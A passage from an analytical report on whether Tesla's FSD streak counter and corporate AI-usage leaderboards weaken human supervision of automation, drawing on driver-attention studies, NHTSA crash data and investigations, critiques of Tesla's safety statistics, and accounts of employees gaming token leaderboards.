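Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. This suggests that drivers dislike losing the system and learn to avoid it, but the evidence is weak because 12 of the 16 lockouts happened to one person. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that this is what attention means. In the phone trials, people likewise improved on what the system measured.

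### Owners' confidence, and the nuisance of stepping in

Owners don't necessarily become careful with longer experience. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of the Super Cruise users, 42% of the Autopilot users and 12% of the ProPILOT users were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving.

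The survey can't show whether using the system made owners overconfident or whether confident people used it more. The three groups also differed in age and sex, and had seen different advertising. Still, the most confident owners had a car that tracked their eyes with a camera and could lock them out of the system. Most owners who had received attention reminders said the reminders made them feel safer using the technology. If feeling safer leads drivers to relax, monitoring could undo part of its benefit, though the survey didn't test this.

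Another IIHS survey is more relevant to intervention-free streaks, because it concerns a small disincentive to stepping in. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, while the GM and Tesla systems in the survey stopped steering when the driver did this. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports the answers of 1,260 owners who watched videos of a car approaching a pickup with a trailer. Owners whose systems allowed shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would carry on hands-free when the pickup drove close to the lane line, and 48% less likely when it weaved in and out of the lane.

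Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, thinks one plausible reason is that drivers find it "a pain to reactivate the system again and again". Under the takeover rule, having to reactivate the system discourages drivers from taking over, as losing a streak does. The comparison with streaks is only an analogy, and the owners described what they would do in situations shown on video, not what they did on the road. The designs also differed by brand, so differences between Ford and Tesla owners could explain some of the gap.

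Under the takeover rule, a small disincentive to take over should matter most in doubtful situations and less in alarming ones. The survey doesn't clearly support this, because the relative gap between the groups was larger for the weaving pickup, the more alarming case. The absolute gap could still have been smaller there if far fewer people in both groups would have kept their hands off.

### Newer systems and city streets

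The cars in these studies are old. FSD drives on city streets, and in cars with a cabin camera it has not required hands on the wheel since version 12.5, according to Singh in *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9*. No comparable month-long study of attention seems to exist for this version of FSD or any later one.

In interviews, owners who tested FSD as an unfinished beta said they found it stressful because they had to be ready for it to do the wrong thing at any moment, whereas Autopilot users described becoming complacent. This fits the finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that people monitor a system better when its reliability varies. It also suggests that FSD's mistakes unintentionally helped keep drivers alert, and that this effect weakened as FSD improved, which would explain Lambert's complacency with version 14.

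*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models, on both city streets and faster roads. About two-thirds involved the carmaker's own system, and the rest involved openpilot, driver assistance software that owners add themselves. The researchers looked closely at 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following the car ahead. In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they had begun to do so before the system switched off.

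In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou compared the shortest time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide at their current speeds) in the five seconds before disengagement and the five seconds after. It was lower after disengagement in 78.5% of cases. When drivers braked, time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement on average.

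This is direct evidence that a situation can keep getting worse after the driver has stepped in, so a driver who hesitates to save a streak may have less time than they think. These drivers weren't necessarily late, since braking takes time to work even after a prompt takeover. Disengagement was also more likely when the car closed in faster than the researchers' model of human braking predicted, which suggests that drivers respond to risk. But a dataset of takeovers leaves out every time a driver should have taken over and didn't.

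Drivers also choose when to rely on automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023) describes an on-road study of people new to vehicle automation. AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time* reports that attention warnings increased over six to eight weeks, but that drivers were less likely to turn the assistance on in heavy traffic or bad weather. A streak that rewards daily use would work against that caution.

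Camera monitoring sometimes fails. Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, reports dozens of cases of drivers falling asleep while using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in the United States and Canada. Owners drive tens of millions of miles a day on FSD, so the number of known cases is a very poor measure of how common the problem is.

The field studies also don't cover everyone who might use FSD. The volunteers in the Autopilot study were between 25 and 58 years old. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) points out that Tesla has advertised FSD with a 93-year-old driver, though its fine print still requires the driver to watch the road.

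### How good the safeguards are

IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial automation in March 2024, and *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) gives the results for 14 systems. Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, systems from GM and Nissan marginal, and the other 11 poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and FSD. IIHS tested Tesla software from before a December 2023 recall, and Tesla has changed its monitoring several times since, so those ratings don't describe its current cars.

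To meet the IIHS standard for reminders, a system must warn an inattentive driver in two ways, such as with a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. It must add another kind of alert or begin slowing the car within 20 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system must begin slowing the car within 35 seconds, call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive.

None of the 14 systems met all the requirements for detecting where drivers were looking and what their hands were doing, and seven didn't give a two-part warning within 15 seconds. Several systems did well on particular tests. When a driver looked away and had both hands full, Teammate gave audible and visual alerts after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. FSD came close to meeting the requirements for reminders.

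The ratings describe how a system responds to an inattentive driver in a test, but finding out whether drivers with better-rated systems notice more hazards would require a study of their behaviour. A few drivers also deliberately defeat monitoring, and a design that works well on inattentive drivers may not stop them.

IIHS also rates systems on whether they keep the driver involved, for example by requiring the driver to start or confirm lane changes and by allowing some manual steering. FSD did poorly on both because it changed lanes without driver input and stopped steering when the driver steered.

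### Tesla's monitoring when the streak counter arrived

Reports differ on whether Tesla made its monitoring looser or stricter when it introduced the live streak counter in May 2026, but they mostly describe different parts of the monitoring. The car's camera can detect more accurately where a driver is looking, while the software lets the driver look away for longer before a warning.

Tesla had relaxed the warnings a year earlier, in FSD version 13.2.9. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reports that the release notes didn't mention the change, but Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief for Autopilot, confirmed it and called it "much needed".

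The counter arrived on May 17, 2026, with version 14.3.3. The release notes, which Tessie archived, list better eye tracking, better handling of glasses and greater accuracy in changing light only as "Upcoming Improvements". Teslarati's *Tesla scales back driver monitoring with latest Full Self-Driving release* reports that Musk confirmed this version was meant to nag drivers significantly less. The Miami Herald reports that users found the monitoring more relaxed, especially in Standard, one of the driving styles owners can choose.

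On June 3, Tesla released a new build of the same FSD version, and its notes listed the eye-tracking improvement as included rather than upcoming (Tessie, *Version 2026.14.6.7*, 2026). Reports of stricter monitoring come from this build. Tesla then said it had already released the improvement in an earlier update without mentioning it in the notes, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026).

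Tesla's explanation fits poorly with its own May 17 notes, which listed the improvement as still to come. The improvement may have reached cars in another build between the two dates, or the May notes may have been wrong. Either way, the notes mention only better detection, not earlier warnings. The release that introduced the counter therefore made warnings more lenient, and better eye tracking either came with it or followed within about two weeks.

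Informal road tests support this reading. In *Teslarati's Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring*, a reporter describes scrolling on a phone for about 80 seconds without a warning in late May, using the Standard driving style. In the June build, a faster style called Hurry gave a warning after about 31 seconds of using the car's screen, and Mad Max, the fastest, was stricter still. One reporter's tests can't show what the car does in general, and these compared phone use with screen use. But 80 seconds, long enough to travel 1.3 miles at 60 mph, is eight times the limit IIHS sets for a first two-part warning.

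Stricter monitoring in faster driving styles makes some sense, since a faster car leaves less time to react. However, Tesla's later notes for version 15 list relaxed monitoring in the faster styles. A build later than the June one, archived as Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.6*, still lists the improved eye tracking.

A camera that detects gaze more accurately would produce fewer false alarms, so it could have allowed stricter supervision without annoying attentive drivers. Tesla appears to have used at least part of the gain in accuracy to let drivers look away for longer. At about the same time, when drivers had more need of a prompt reminder, it introduced a reward for not intervening.

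### Time or use

Drivers in these studies chose how much to use the automation, so the researchers could see how attention changed over a month but not how much of the change came from using the system. By week four, volunteers also knew the cabin and controls better and felt more comfortable in a car that wasn't theirs, which could also have affected their attention.

In the Volvo study, distraction rose in groups A and B while hours on Pilot Assist across all three groups fell from 22 in the first half of the month to 9.5 in the second. The rise in distraction therefore can't have come from heavier use in the second half, though it could have come from the experience drivers had built up.

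It could also have come from a change in who was using the system. Suppose one driver is distracted 5% of the time and another 30%, and both drive the same number of hours on automation. Their average is 17.5%. If the more attentive driver stops using the system, the average rises to 30%, although neither driver has become less attentive. Reagan and colleagues suspect that drivers who tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then gave it up widened the differences in the earlier study of group A.

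In the Autopilot study, drivers who got escalated warnings had typically driven more miles with Autopilot, which hints that use itself reduces attention. But more miles also give a driver more chances to get a warning. Someone who wants to answer messages also has a reason to turn Autopilot on more often, in which case the distraction causes the use.

A reward could increase total distraction by shifting hours from manual driving to automation, even if drivers stayed as attentive as before in each mode. Over the whole month, group C drivers were distracted 17% of the time when driving manually and 32% of the time when using Pilot Assist. At those rates, raising the automated share of driving from 50% to 70% would raise total distraction from about 25% of the time to 28%. At group A's rates, the same change would lower it slightly, from 12.5% to about 12%. These estimates assume that drivers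 would be distracted as often in the added hours of automation as in the existing ones.

A minute of distraction may also be less dangerous when the car is steering and controlling its speed. Reagan and colleagues write that this should be true, all else being equal, but that nobody has yet demonstrated it.

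## What crash and incident data can and cannot show

Crash records are of limited use for judging how dangerous that distraction is, or whether a streak counter makes it worse. US carmakers must report serious crashes that involve driver assistance, and Tesla publishes its own crash rates. Both sources help with counting crashes, but they contain little information about how well the driver was supervising and none about streaks.

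### What carmakers have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. They must report a crash involving Level 2 driver assistance if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The report is due within five days of the carmaker learning about the crash.

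NHTSA narrowed its crash reporting rules, effective June 16, 2025. Carmakers used to have to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle needed towing, but a tow alone no longer counts, according to *US weakens crash reporting requirements* (2025) by ETSC, a European road safety group. Counts for the spring of 2025 therefore include some crashes that carmakers could leave out a year later.

In May 2026, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it rejects proposals to collect data on fleet mileage and near misses, mainly because they would give carmakers more work. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of possible defects, and it can follow up by asking a carmaker for more information. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, so the requirements may still change.

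Nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports without mileage data. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports, nearly 4,000 crashes so far, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek believes Tesla owners drive the most miles with driver assistance. Tesla is also more likely than some rivals to learn of a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose cars send crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to get in touch. Tesla's large share therefore doesn't show that its system is more dangerous.

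The 30-second rule helps in studying supervision because it includes crashes in which the driver took over too late. NHTSA says the rule allows for the time a handover takes and for confusion about whether the system is on. But a driver who hesitates for a second and narrowly misses a cyclist doesn't appear in the data. If a streak makes drivers slower to take over, most of the late takeovers will probably end in near misses like this, with only a few ending in a reportable crash.

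### What Tesla redacts

Carmakers can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driver assistance system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. Electrek found that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. According to Electrek, Tesla released the narratives of 17 robotaxi crashes in May 2026, but carmakers report those under a different category from Level 2 crashes.

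The version number is the most important missing information for studying streaks. The live counter arrived with FSD version 14.3.3, so the version would show whether a crashed car could have had a counter. Without the version number, an outsider often can't tell whether the driver was using FSD or Autopilot.

The published reports have no field for a streak or badge, so even if every existing field were disclosed, readers could not tell how long the driver's streak was or how close the driver was to the next milestone. Tesla could presumably find out, since its cars track current and longest streaks and it holds detailed logs of many crashes.

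The counts may also be incomplete for recent months. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it was investigating many reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes.

Electrek has tried to get around the redactions by matching the time, place and type of car in Tesla's reports to local news stories. It had identified nine fatal crashes this way by mid-October 2026, and in November Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. This has revealed that driver assistance was involved in crashes that the public thought were ordinary accidents. But the cases aren't a representative sample, because Electrek can only match crashes that made the news.

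### What federal investigators ask about the driver

NHTSA has been investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility and whether it breaks traffic laws. Both investigations consider whether drivers had a fair chance to step in.

The visibility investigation, EA26002, is further along. NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 from an inquiry opened in October 2024, and it covers about 3.2 million cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA was examining six incidents beyond those it had already counted. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD failed to detect that conditions such as glare or dust had impaired its cameras, or failed to alert the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have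 made a difference in three of the nine.

A late warning doesn't necessarily make a crash unavoidable, because drivers can usually see glare or fog themselves. But they can't see that the car has lost track of the vehicle ahead, which NHTSA found had happened in further crashes it learned about from Tesla. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or "that they were responsible for intervention". Drivers who don't know they are responsible for stepping in can't supervise the car properly, whether or not they have a streak.

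In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla which activities it considers acceptable while FSD is driving and how these affect a driver's ability to take over. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed a warning about degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies that FSD can do more than it can. The statements include Musk's reply about texting and a post in which he recommends making espresso while the car drives.

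NHTSA sent this letter about six weeks after the live streak counter appeared, but the letter doesn't mention streaks or badges. The most closely related question is how FSD's design encourages drivers to stay engaged when the monitoring system isn't warning them. Tesla could answer without mentioning the counter, though a complete answer should include it.

Tesla's reply was due on August 12, and NHTSA appears not to have announced an outcome. According to Electrek, NHTSA usually completes this kind of investigation within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. If NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*).

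The investigation into traffic violations, PE25012, is still at the preliminary stage. It concerns cars on FSD that ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or drove straight from turn-only lanes. When NHTSA opened the investigation in 2025, it knew of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. By December it had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the crash-reporting order and 4 media reports, some of which may describe the same incident.

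NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla to judge, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. It also requests a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that shows the car's planned actions, whether the system classified the driver as attentive, and when the driver steered or braked.

The answers would be more useful than any crash count for understanding supervision. Suppose an attentive driver could have prevented 10 of 14 crashes, and the other four happened too fast for anyone to react. A reward that weakens supervision could have contributed only to the 10. The timelines would also help separate drivers who weren't looking from drivers who were looking but waited too long. A streak is most likely to affect the second group.

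This was also the question that Tesla took longest to answer. NHTSA (2026) extended the original deadline of January 19, 2026, to April 17 for this question, and doesn't seem to have published the answer. NHTSA sent its letter four months before Tesla announced the app with the day streak, so it couldn't have asked about streaks.

No federal investigation or public crash dataset appears to record streaks or badges. But NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on and off, so it may be able to calculate crash rates that outsiders can't.

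### How many times safer FSD is

Tesla has claimed much larger safety advantages for FSD than the roughly twofold one in its own European data. Its chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Musk showed a chart with the figure "85% less crashes", which would make it nearly seven times safer. Reuters examined these claims in May 2026, and Senators Markey and Blumenthal summarised its findings in their June letter to NHTSA, which Senator Markey's office published.

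Tesla reports one serious crash every 5.5 million miles on FSD and one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver, a ratio of about 8.3. Part of this difference comes from comparing different kinds of crash. According to the senators, Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but the federal data it used for other drivers covered crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many of those are less severe. If, for illustration, only half of the towed crashes set off an airbag, the average driver would have one airbag crash every 1.32 million miles, and the ratio would fall to about 4.2. Reuters found that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag crashes instead.

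Another part of the difference comes from the cars. The average vehicle on US roads is much older than the average Tesla and less likely to brake automatically in an emergency. A driver who swaps a 12-year-old car for a new Tesla may be safer even if they never turn FSD on.

Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas deals with both problems, because the cars are similar and Tesla counts crashes the same way for both. The comparison reduces the advantage to 2.4 in the February 2026 figures. Adjusting Tesla's 2025 data for road type reduces it further, to about 2.

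| What Tesla compares with FSD | Differences that remain | How many times safer FSD appears |
|---|---|---|
| The average US driver | Type of crash, age of car, road, driver and conditions | 8.3 |
| Manually driven Teslas with modern safety features | Road, driver and conditions | 2.4 |
| Manually driven Teslas on the same types of road | Driver and conditions | about 2 |
| The same drivers in the same conditions | None of the above | Unknown |

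The rows use figures from different periods, so the differences between them are approximate. They still show that most of the headline advantage disappears when the comparison is with Tesla's own cars.

The missing comparison in the last row could bias the results substantially. Suppose FSD and manual driving are equally safe, with one crash every 4 million miles in clear weather and one every million miles in bad weather. If 95% of FSD miles but only 80% of manual miles are in clear weather, FSD would have 0.29 crashes per million miles and manual driving would have 0.40. FSD would look 28% safer although it made no difference. FSD could also look less safe than it is if, for example, tired drivers are more likely to turn it on.

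Tesla and NHTSA also disagree about when a crash counts as involving driver assistance. Tesla counts a crash towards FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of it. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds, and its visibility investigation uses 15. Under Tesla's rule, if the car puts a driver in a bad position and the driver takes control eight seconds before a crash, the crash counts as manual driving. But a 30-second window can include crashes that have nothing to do with FSD, because a car at 60 mph travels half a mile in that time and the driver can easily make an unrelated mistake.

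Suppose that 40 crashes in Tesla's 2025 data happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD was last on. Adding them to the 382 major collisions Tesla counted would give 422, compared with about 750 expected at the manual rate. The manual rate would then be about 1.8 times the FSD rate, instead of about 2 times. So the five-second window probably explains much less of Tesla's headline claim than the choice of cars and crash types does.

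Tesla may miss some severe crashes because its count depends on cars being able to send data afterwards. Missing these crashes makes FSD look safer in comparisons with federal statistics, which don't rely on Tesla's data link. It should affect comparisons with manually driven Teslas less, since a violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data in those cars too.

The senators asked NHTSA whether it had checked Tesla's claims, and urged it to require that any published safety statistic include the mileage, road type and method behind it. They also cited former Tesla video labellers, who told Reuters about cars on FSD that crashed into a concrete wall or nearly hit children. These accounts are evidence that FSD makes serious errors, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the workers saw only a selection of its driving.

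Insurers could eventually provide an independent check, since they know what they pay out in claims. Lemonade's discount isn't such a check yet, because the company justifies it with Tesla's data.

Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its supervisor together. If a car has one major collision every 5.3 million miles but needs a critical intervention about every 2,000, as Lambert estimates from his own driving, then drivers make about 2,650 critical interventions for each major collision. If one in ten of these prevents a major collision, drivers prevent 265 for every one that happens, and the collision rate would double if they missed another 0.4% of the critical situations. The inputs are rough, but they suggest that a good crash record depends heavily on drivers continuing to step in, so it isn't evidence that they can safely do so less often.

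### Crashes with different failures of supervision

Kyle Shanahan's crash in 2026 resulted from a mistaken belief that driver assistance was on. Better driver monitoring might not have helped unless it also worked during manual driving. Level 2 crash data can miss such cases because a carmaker doesn't have to report a crash as Level 2 if driver assistance has been off for more than 30 seconds, even if the driver looked away only because they trusted the automation.

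In Batavia, Illinois, on March 25, 2026, a Tesla Model Y turned left across the path of a pickup and hit it. A passenger in the Tesla died. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, found that Tesla had reported driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", with the car turning at 24 mph. The headline goes further than the filing, in which the software version is redacted. The turn at a junction suggests that the system was Full Self-Driving (FSD), but the public record doesn't confirm this.

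Such a turn is hard to supervise. A person driving by hand only has to decide whether there is room to go, but a supervisor also has to guess whether the car has detected the oncoming vehicle. At 24 mph the car covers 35 feet every second, so braking once it is obvious that the car won't wait may leave it in the oncoming lane. What the driver in Batavia saw or did isn't publicly known. The crash happened before Tesla released either streak, so neither could have contributed.

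Sometimes the driver's own action causes the crash. In Texas, a Tesla ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. An entry recording only that driver assistance was on shortly before a crash like this would suggest that the automation failed.

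There is no evidence that a streak contributed to any of these crashes. They differ enough that a single total of "driver-assistance crashes" would hide what went wrong in each. A streak counter could plausibly make a driver hesitate to take over during a risky left turn, but it would be unlikely to explain why someone pressed the accelerator to the floor.

### Why a comparison around May 2026 would mislead

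An obvious test of the streak counter is whether crashes increased after Tesla released it on May 17, 2026, and they did. According to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla reported 135 driver-assistance crashes for March, 207 for May, 209 for June and a record 236 for July. These totals include Autopilot as well as FSD.

However, the counter doesn't explain the timing of the increase very well. Most of the increase came between March and May, but drivers didn't have the counter until the second half of May. Between May and July, when the counter could have had more effect, reports rose by only 14%. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, an increase or decrease at least that large would happen by chance about one time in six.

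More driving could also explain the record number of reports. Owners were driving about 29 million miles a day on FSD in late April. If daily mileage also averaged 29 million in May and had grown to 33 million by July, reports per mile would have been the same in both months. Lambert gives no mileage for either month, so the record total can't show whether driving with the system became more dangerous.

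Even with the right mileage, the comparison couldn't isolate the counter, because so much else changed around the same time:

- Version 14.3.3 changed how the car drives, and Tesla released further versions over the summer.
- Tesla let drivers look away for longer before a warning, and improved its eye tracking at about the same time.
- The Self-Driving app had introduced a day streak and one-tap subscriptions in the weeks before, which may have brought in less experienced users.
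- Milestone badges followed in June, when summer was also bringing more holiday traffic and motorcyclists onto the roads.

These changes can offset each other. Suppose the new software cut the crash risk per mile by 10%, while looser monitoring and the counter each raised it by 5%. The risk would then be 0.90 × 1.05 × 1.05, or about 0.99 times what it was before. Tesla could truthfully say that crashes per mile fell slightly after it introduced the counter, even though they would have fallen further without it. Conversely, if a software update made crashes more frequent, people could wrongly blame a harmless counter introduced at the same time.

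Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would remove seasonal effects, but the reporting rules changed in mid-June 2025. Comparing May 2025 with May 2026 would make any increase look too small, because only the 2025 count includes crashes that were reportable solely because a vehicle was towed. Comparing July 2025 with July 2026 is safer because both months fall under the new rules, although the software was updated in between.

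Older Teslas could serve as a comparison group, since the Self-Driving app is available only on cars with the AI4 computer. If crashes rose in newer cars but not in older ones, the season couldn't be the reason. But the older cars probably didn't get the rest of the May release either, including the new driving software and the relaxed monitoring, so the comparison would measure the effect of the whole release. It would also require mileage for each type of car, which Tesla has but the public doesn't.

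The counter's effect may also be too small to find in crash totals. Suppose the counter doubled the crash risk for the most competitive drivers, who account for 5% of miles, and didn't affect anyone else. Crashes across the fleet would rise by 5%. A researcher would need about 6,400 crashes from before the counter was introduced, and about as many from after, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 95% confidence level. At 200 crashes a month, that would take more than two and a half years on each side, with no change in anything else that affects the crash rate.

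Individual crashes after the release don't help much either. Shortly after midnight on July 12, eight weeks after the counter appeared, a Model 3 turned left in front of a motorcycle in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, and three people died. Lambert reports that Tesla told NHTSA driver assistance was on but redacted the software version. So an outsider can't tell from the filing whether the car had a streak counter, let alone whether the driver had a streak to protect.

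Drivers take over far more often than they crash, so takeovers would provide far more data. Tesla could run a controlled trial of otherwise identical cars with and without the counter, and measure directly whether drivers with the counter take over later. It could then look for changes among drivers with long streaks without waiting for enough of them to crash.

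## Usage leaderboards and the review of code written by AI agents

Software companies have much better records of supervision than road safety agencies do. A coding tool can log every command an engineer approves and every run they stop, and code-hosting sites store each proposed change with its reviewers' comments. Researchers have used these records to study how carefully people check an agent's work. In 2026 many employers simply counted how much AI each person used, and some ranked people by that count.

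### What employers counted

The best-known ranking was Meta's. An employee built it on the company intranet from internal data and called it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 who used the most tokens, with titles such as "Token Legend" and "Session Immortal". Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse* (2026), reports that Meta employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese article on token rankings, puts the top user's total at about 281 billion tokens.

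Ege Erdil estimates that an agent running nonstop uses 700 million tokens a week. At that rate, Meta's average of about 708 million tokens per employee over the month is about what one agent would use in a week. The top user's total equals about 94 agents running day and night for the whole month. Much of that would be text the agents read rather than wrote, but nobody could closely follow the work of 94 agents.

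Microsoft has had a similar leaderboard since January. Orosz found very senior engineers in its top five, although people at that level had written little code in the past. He also found that the top 20 included vice-presidents who spend most of the day in meetings. Salesforce gave staff a desktop widget, updated every 15 minutes, that showed their own spending beside a minimum of $100 a month on one coding tool and $70 on another. Employees could also look up what any colleague had spent.

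Amazon's version, Kirorank, scored activity on Kiro, the company's own coding platform. It came with internal badges called PhoneTool awards, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). The Star reports that companies that sell AI models have also given trophies to heavy users. Like Tesla, these companies earn more when customers use the product more.

These features measure usage, as Tesla's mileage statistics do. None of them appears to reset when an engineer stops the agent, and sending an agent back to redo bad work raises the token count. A token leaderboard therefore doesn't penalise an intervention the way an intervention-free streak does. If it weakens supervision, it probably does so by rewarding people for starting more work than they can check.

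Usage metrics can affect employees' performance reviews and jobs as well as their leaderboard titles. Meta's head of human resources told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 performance reviews, according to Huxiu. The article also says that 26 employees sued Meta after it laid off nearly 8,000 people in May. They allege that the company considered token use and AI activity when choosing whom to dismiss, and that it kept counting while people were on sick or parental leave. Huxiu's account is second-hand.

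### How people raised their numbers

A Microsoft engineer told Orosz that they inflate their AI usage by asking the agent questions that the documentation already answers, having it build prototypes of features nobody plans to ship, and giving it tasks that would be quicker to do by hand. The engineer was new to the company and wanted to avoid seeming to use "too little AI", but had no interest in topping the leaderboard. At Salesforce, developers looked up their colleagues' AI spending and aimed to spend slightly more than the average.

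Some Amazon employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb an internal AI leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. At the time, the company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI. One employee told 404 Media that they cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) also describes pressure from management.

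Such accounts show that people game token counts, but not how many do. The best measurement comes from outside the software industry. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 staff, including salespeople and engineers, to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Anyone who missed the target got a warning the first time and a 200-yuan fine after that.

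The requirement got people to try the tool. Only 14.8% had used it in the month before, and another 31.2% used it for the first time in the month after. But 31% of the queries were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work. Of the employees who used the assistant, 95% sent at most 220 queries, and activity surged at the end of each month.

After three months the company halved the target. Some branches switched at once, but 15 were still enforcing the old target in December, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut about 29 queries per employee per month, roughly 26 of which were repeated or off-task. Useful queries hardly changed. Salespeople under the lower target also sold 7% more. That seems a large gain from making 26 fewer wasted queries, so something else may have contributed.

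This is causal evidence that a usage target can fill the logs with junk entries. It applies to coding only by analogy, and the researchers didn't measure whether employees checked the assistant's answers.

### Why companies dropped the rankings

Meta took its leaderboard down in April, within about two days of a press report on it. Amazon had closed the Kirorank leaderboard by early June. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* says that employees built it. Amazon's announcement said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* reports that a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," and that Amazon's later guidelines say usage isn't the goal.

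Cost was a common complaint. Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*. Orosz puts Meta's 30-day total at $900 million at list prices, though Meta probably paid far less.

Companies still track token use. In a survey reported in LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026), 58% of respondents said their organisation measures AI's impact this way, and 57% called the measure ineffective. Shopify, which built the first token leaderboard Orosz knows of, kept the numbers but renamed the page a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are building, and an automatic cut-off stops an agent if its spending suddenly jumps.

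Companies mostly said they closed their leaderboards because of waste and a weak link between token use and results. None appears to have said that code review had got worse, so the closures aren't evidence that leaderboards harmed it.

### What connects a leaderboard to careless code

Most of the gaming that employees describe does not harm code review. If an engineer asks for a prototype and throws it away, the company loses money, but no reviewer has to read the code. The risk comes from code that people generate to raise their scores and then merge.

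The only direct report of this comes from a developer at Meta, who told Orosz that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some serious outages, almost as if a colleague had cared more about the quantity of code than its quality. That is one person's impression of a colleague's motives, and nobody has published the incident reports.

DORA, a research programme on software teams, infers the same connection but does not measure it. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, argues that developers with an incentive to maximise output could become more willing to accept poor AI-written code "without rigorous review". Conaway accepts that leaderboards can get hesitant developers to experiment and can help good methods spread, but DORA has also heard of developers hiding their best prompts to stay ahead of colleagues.

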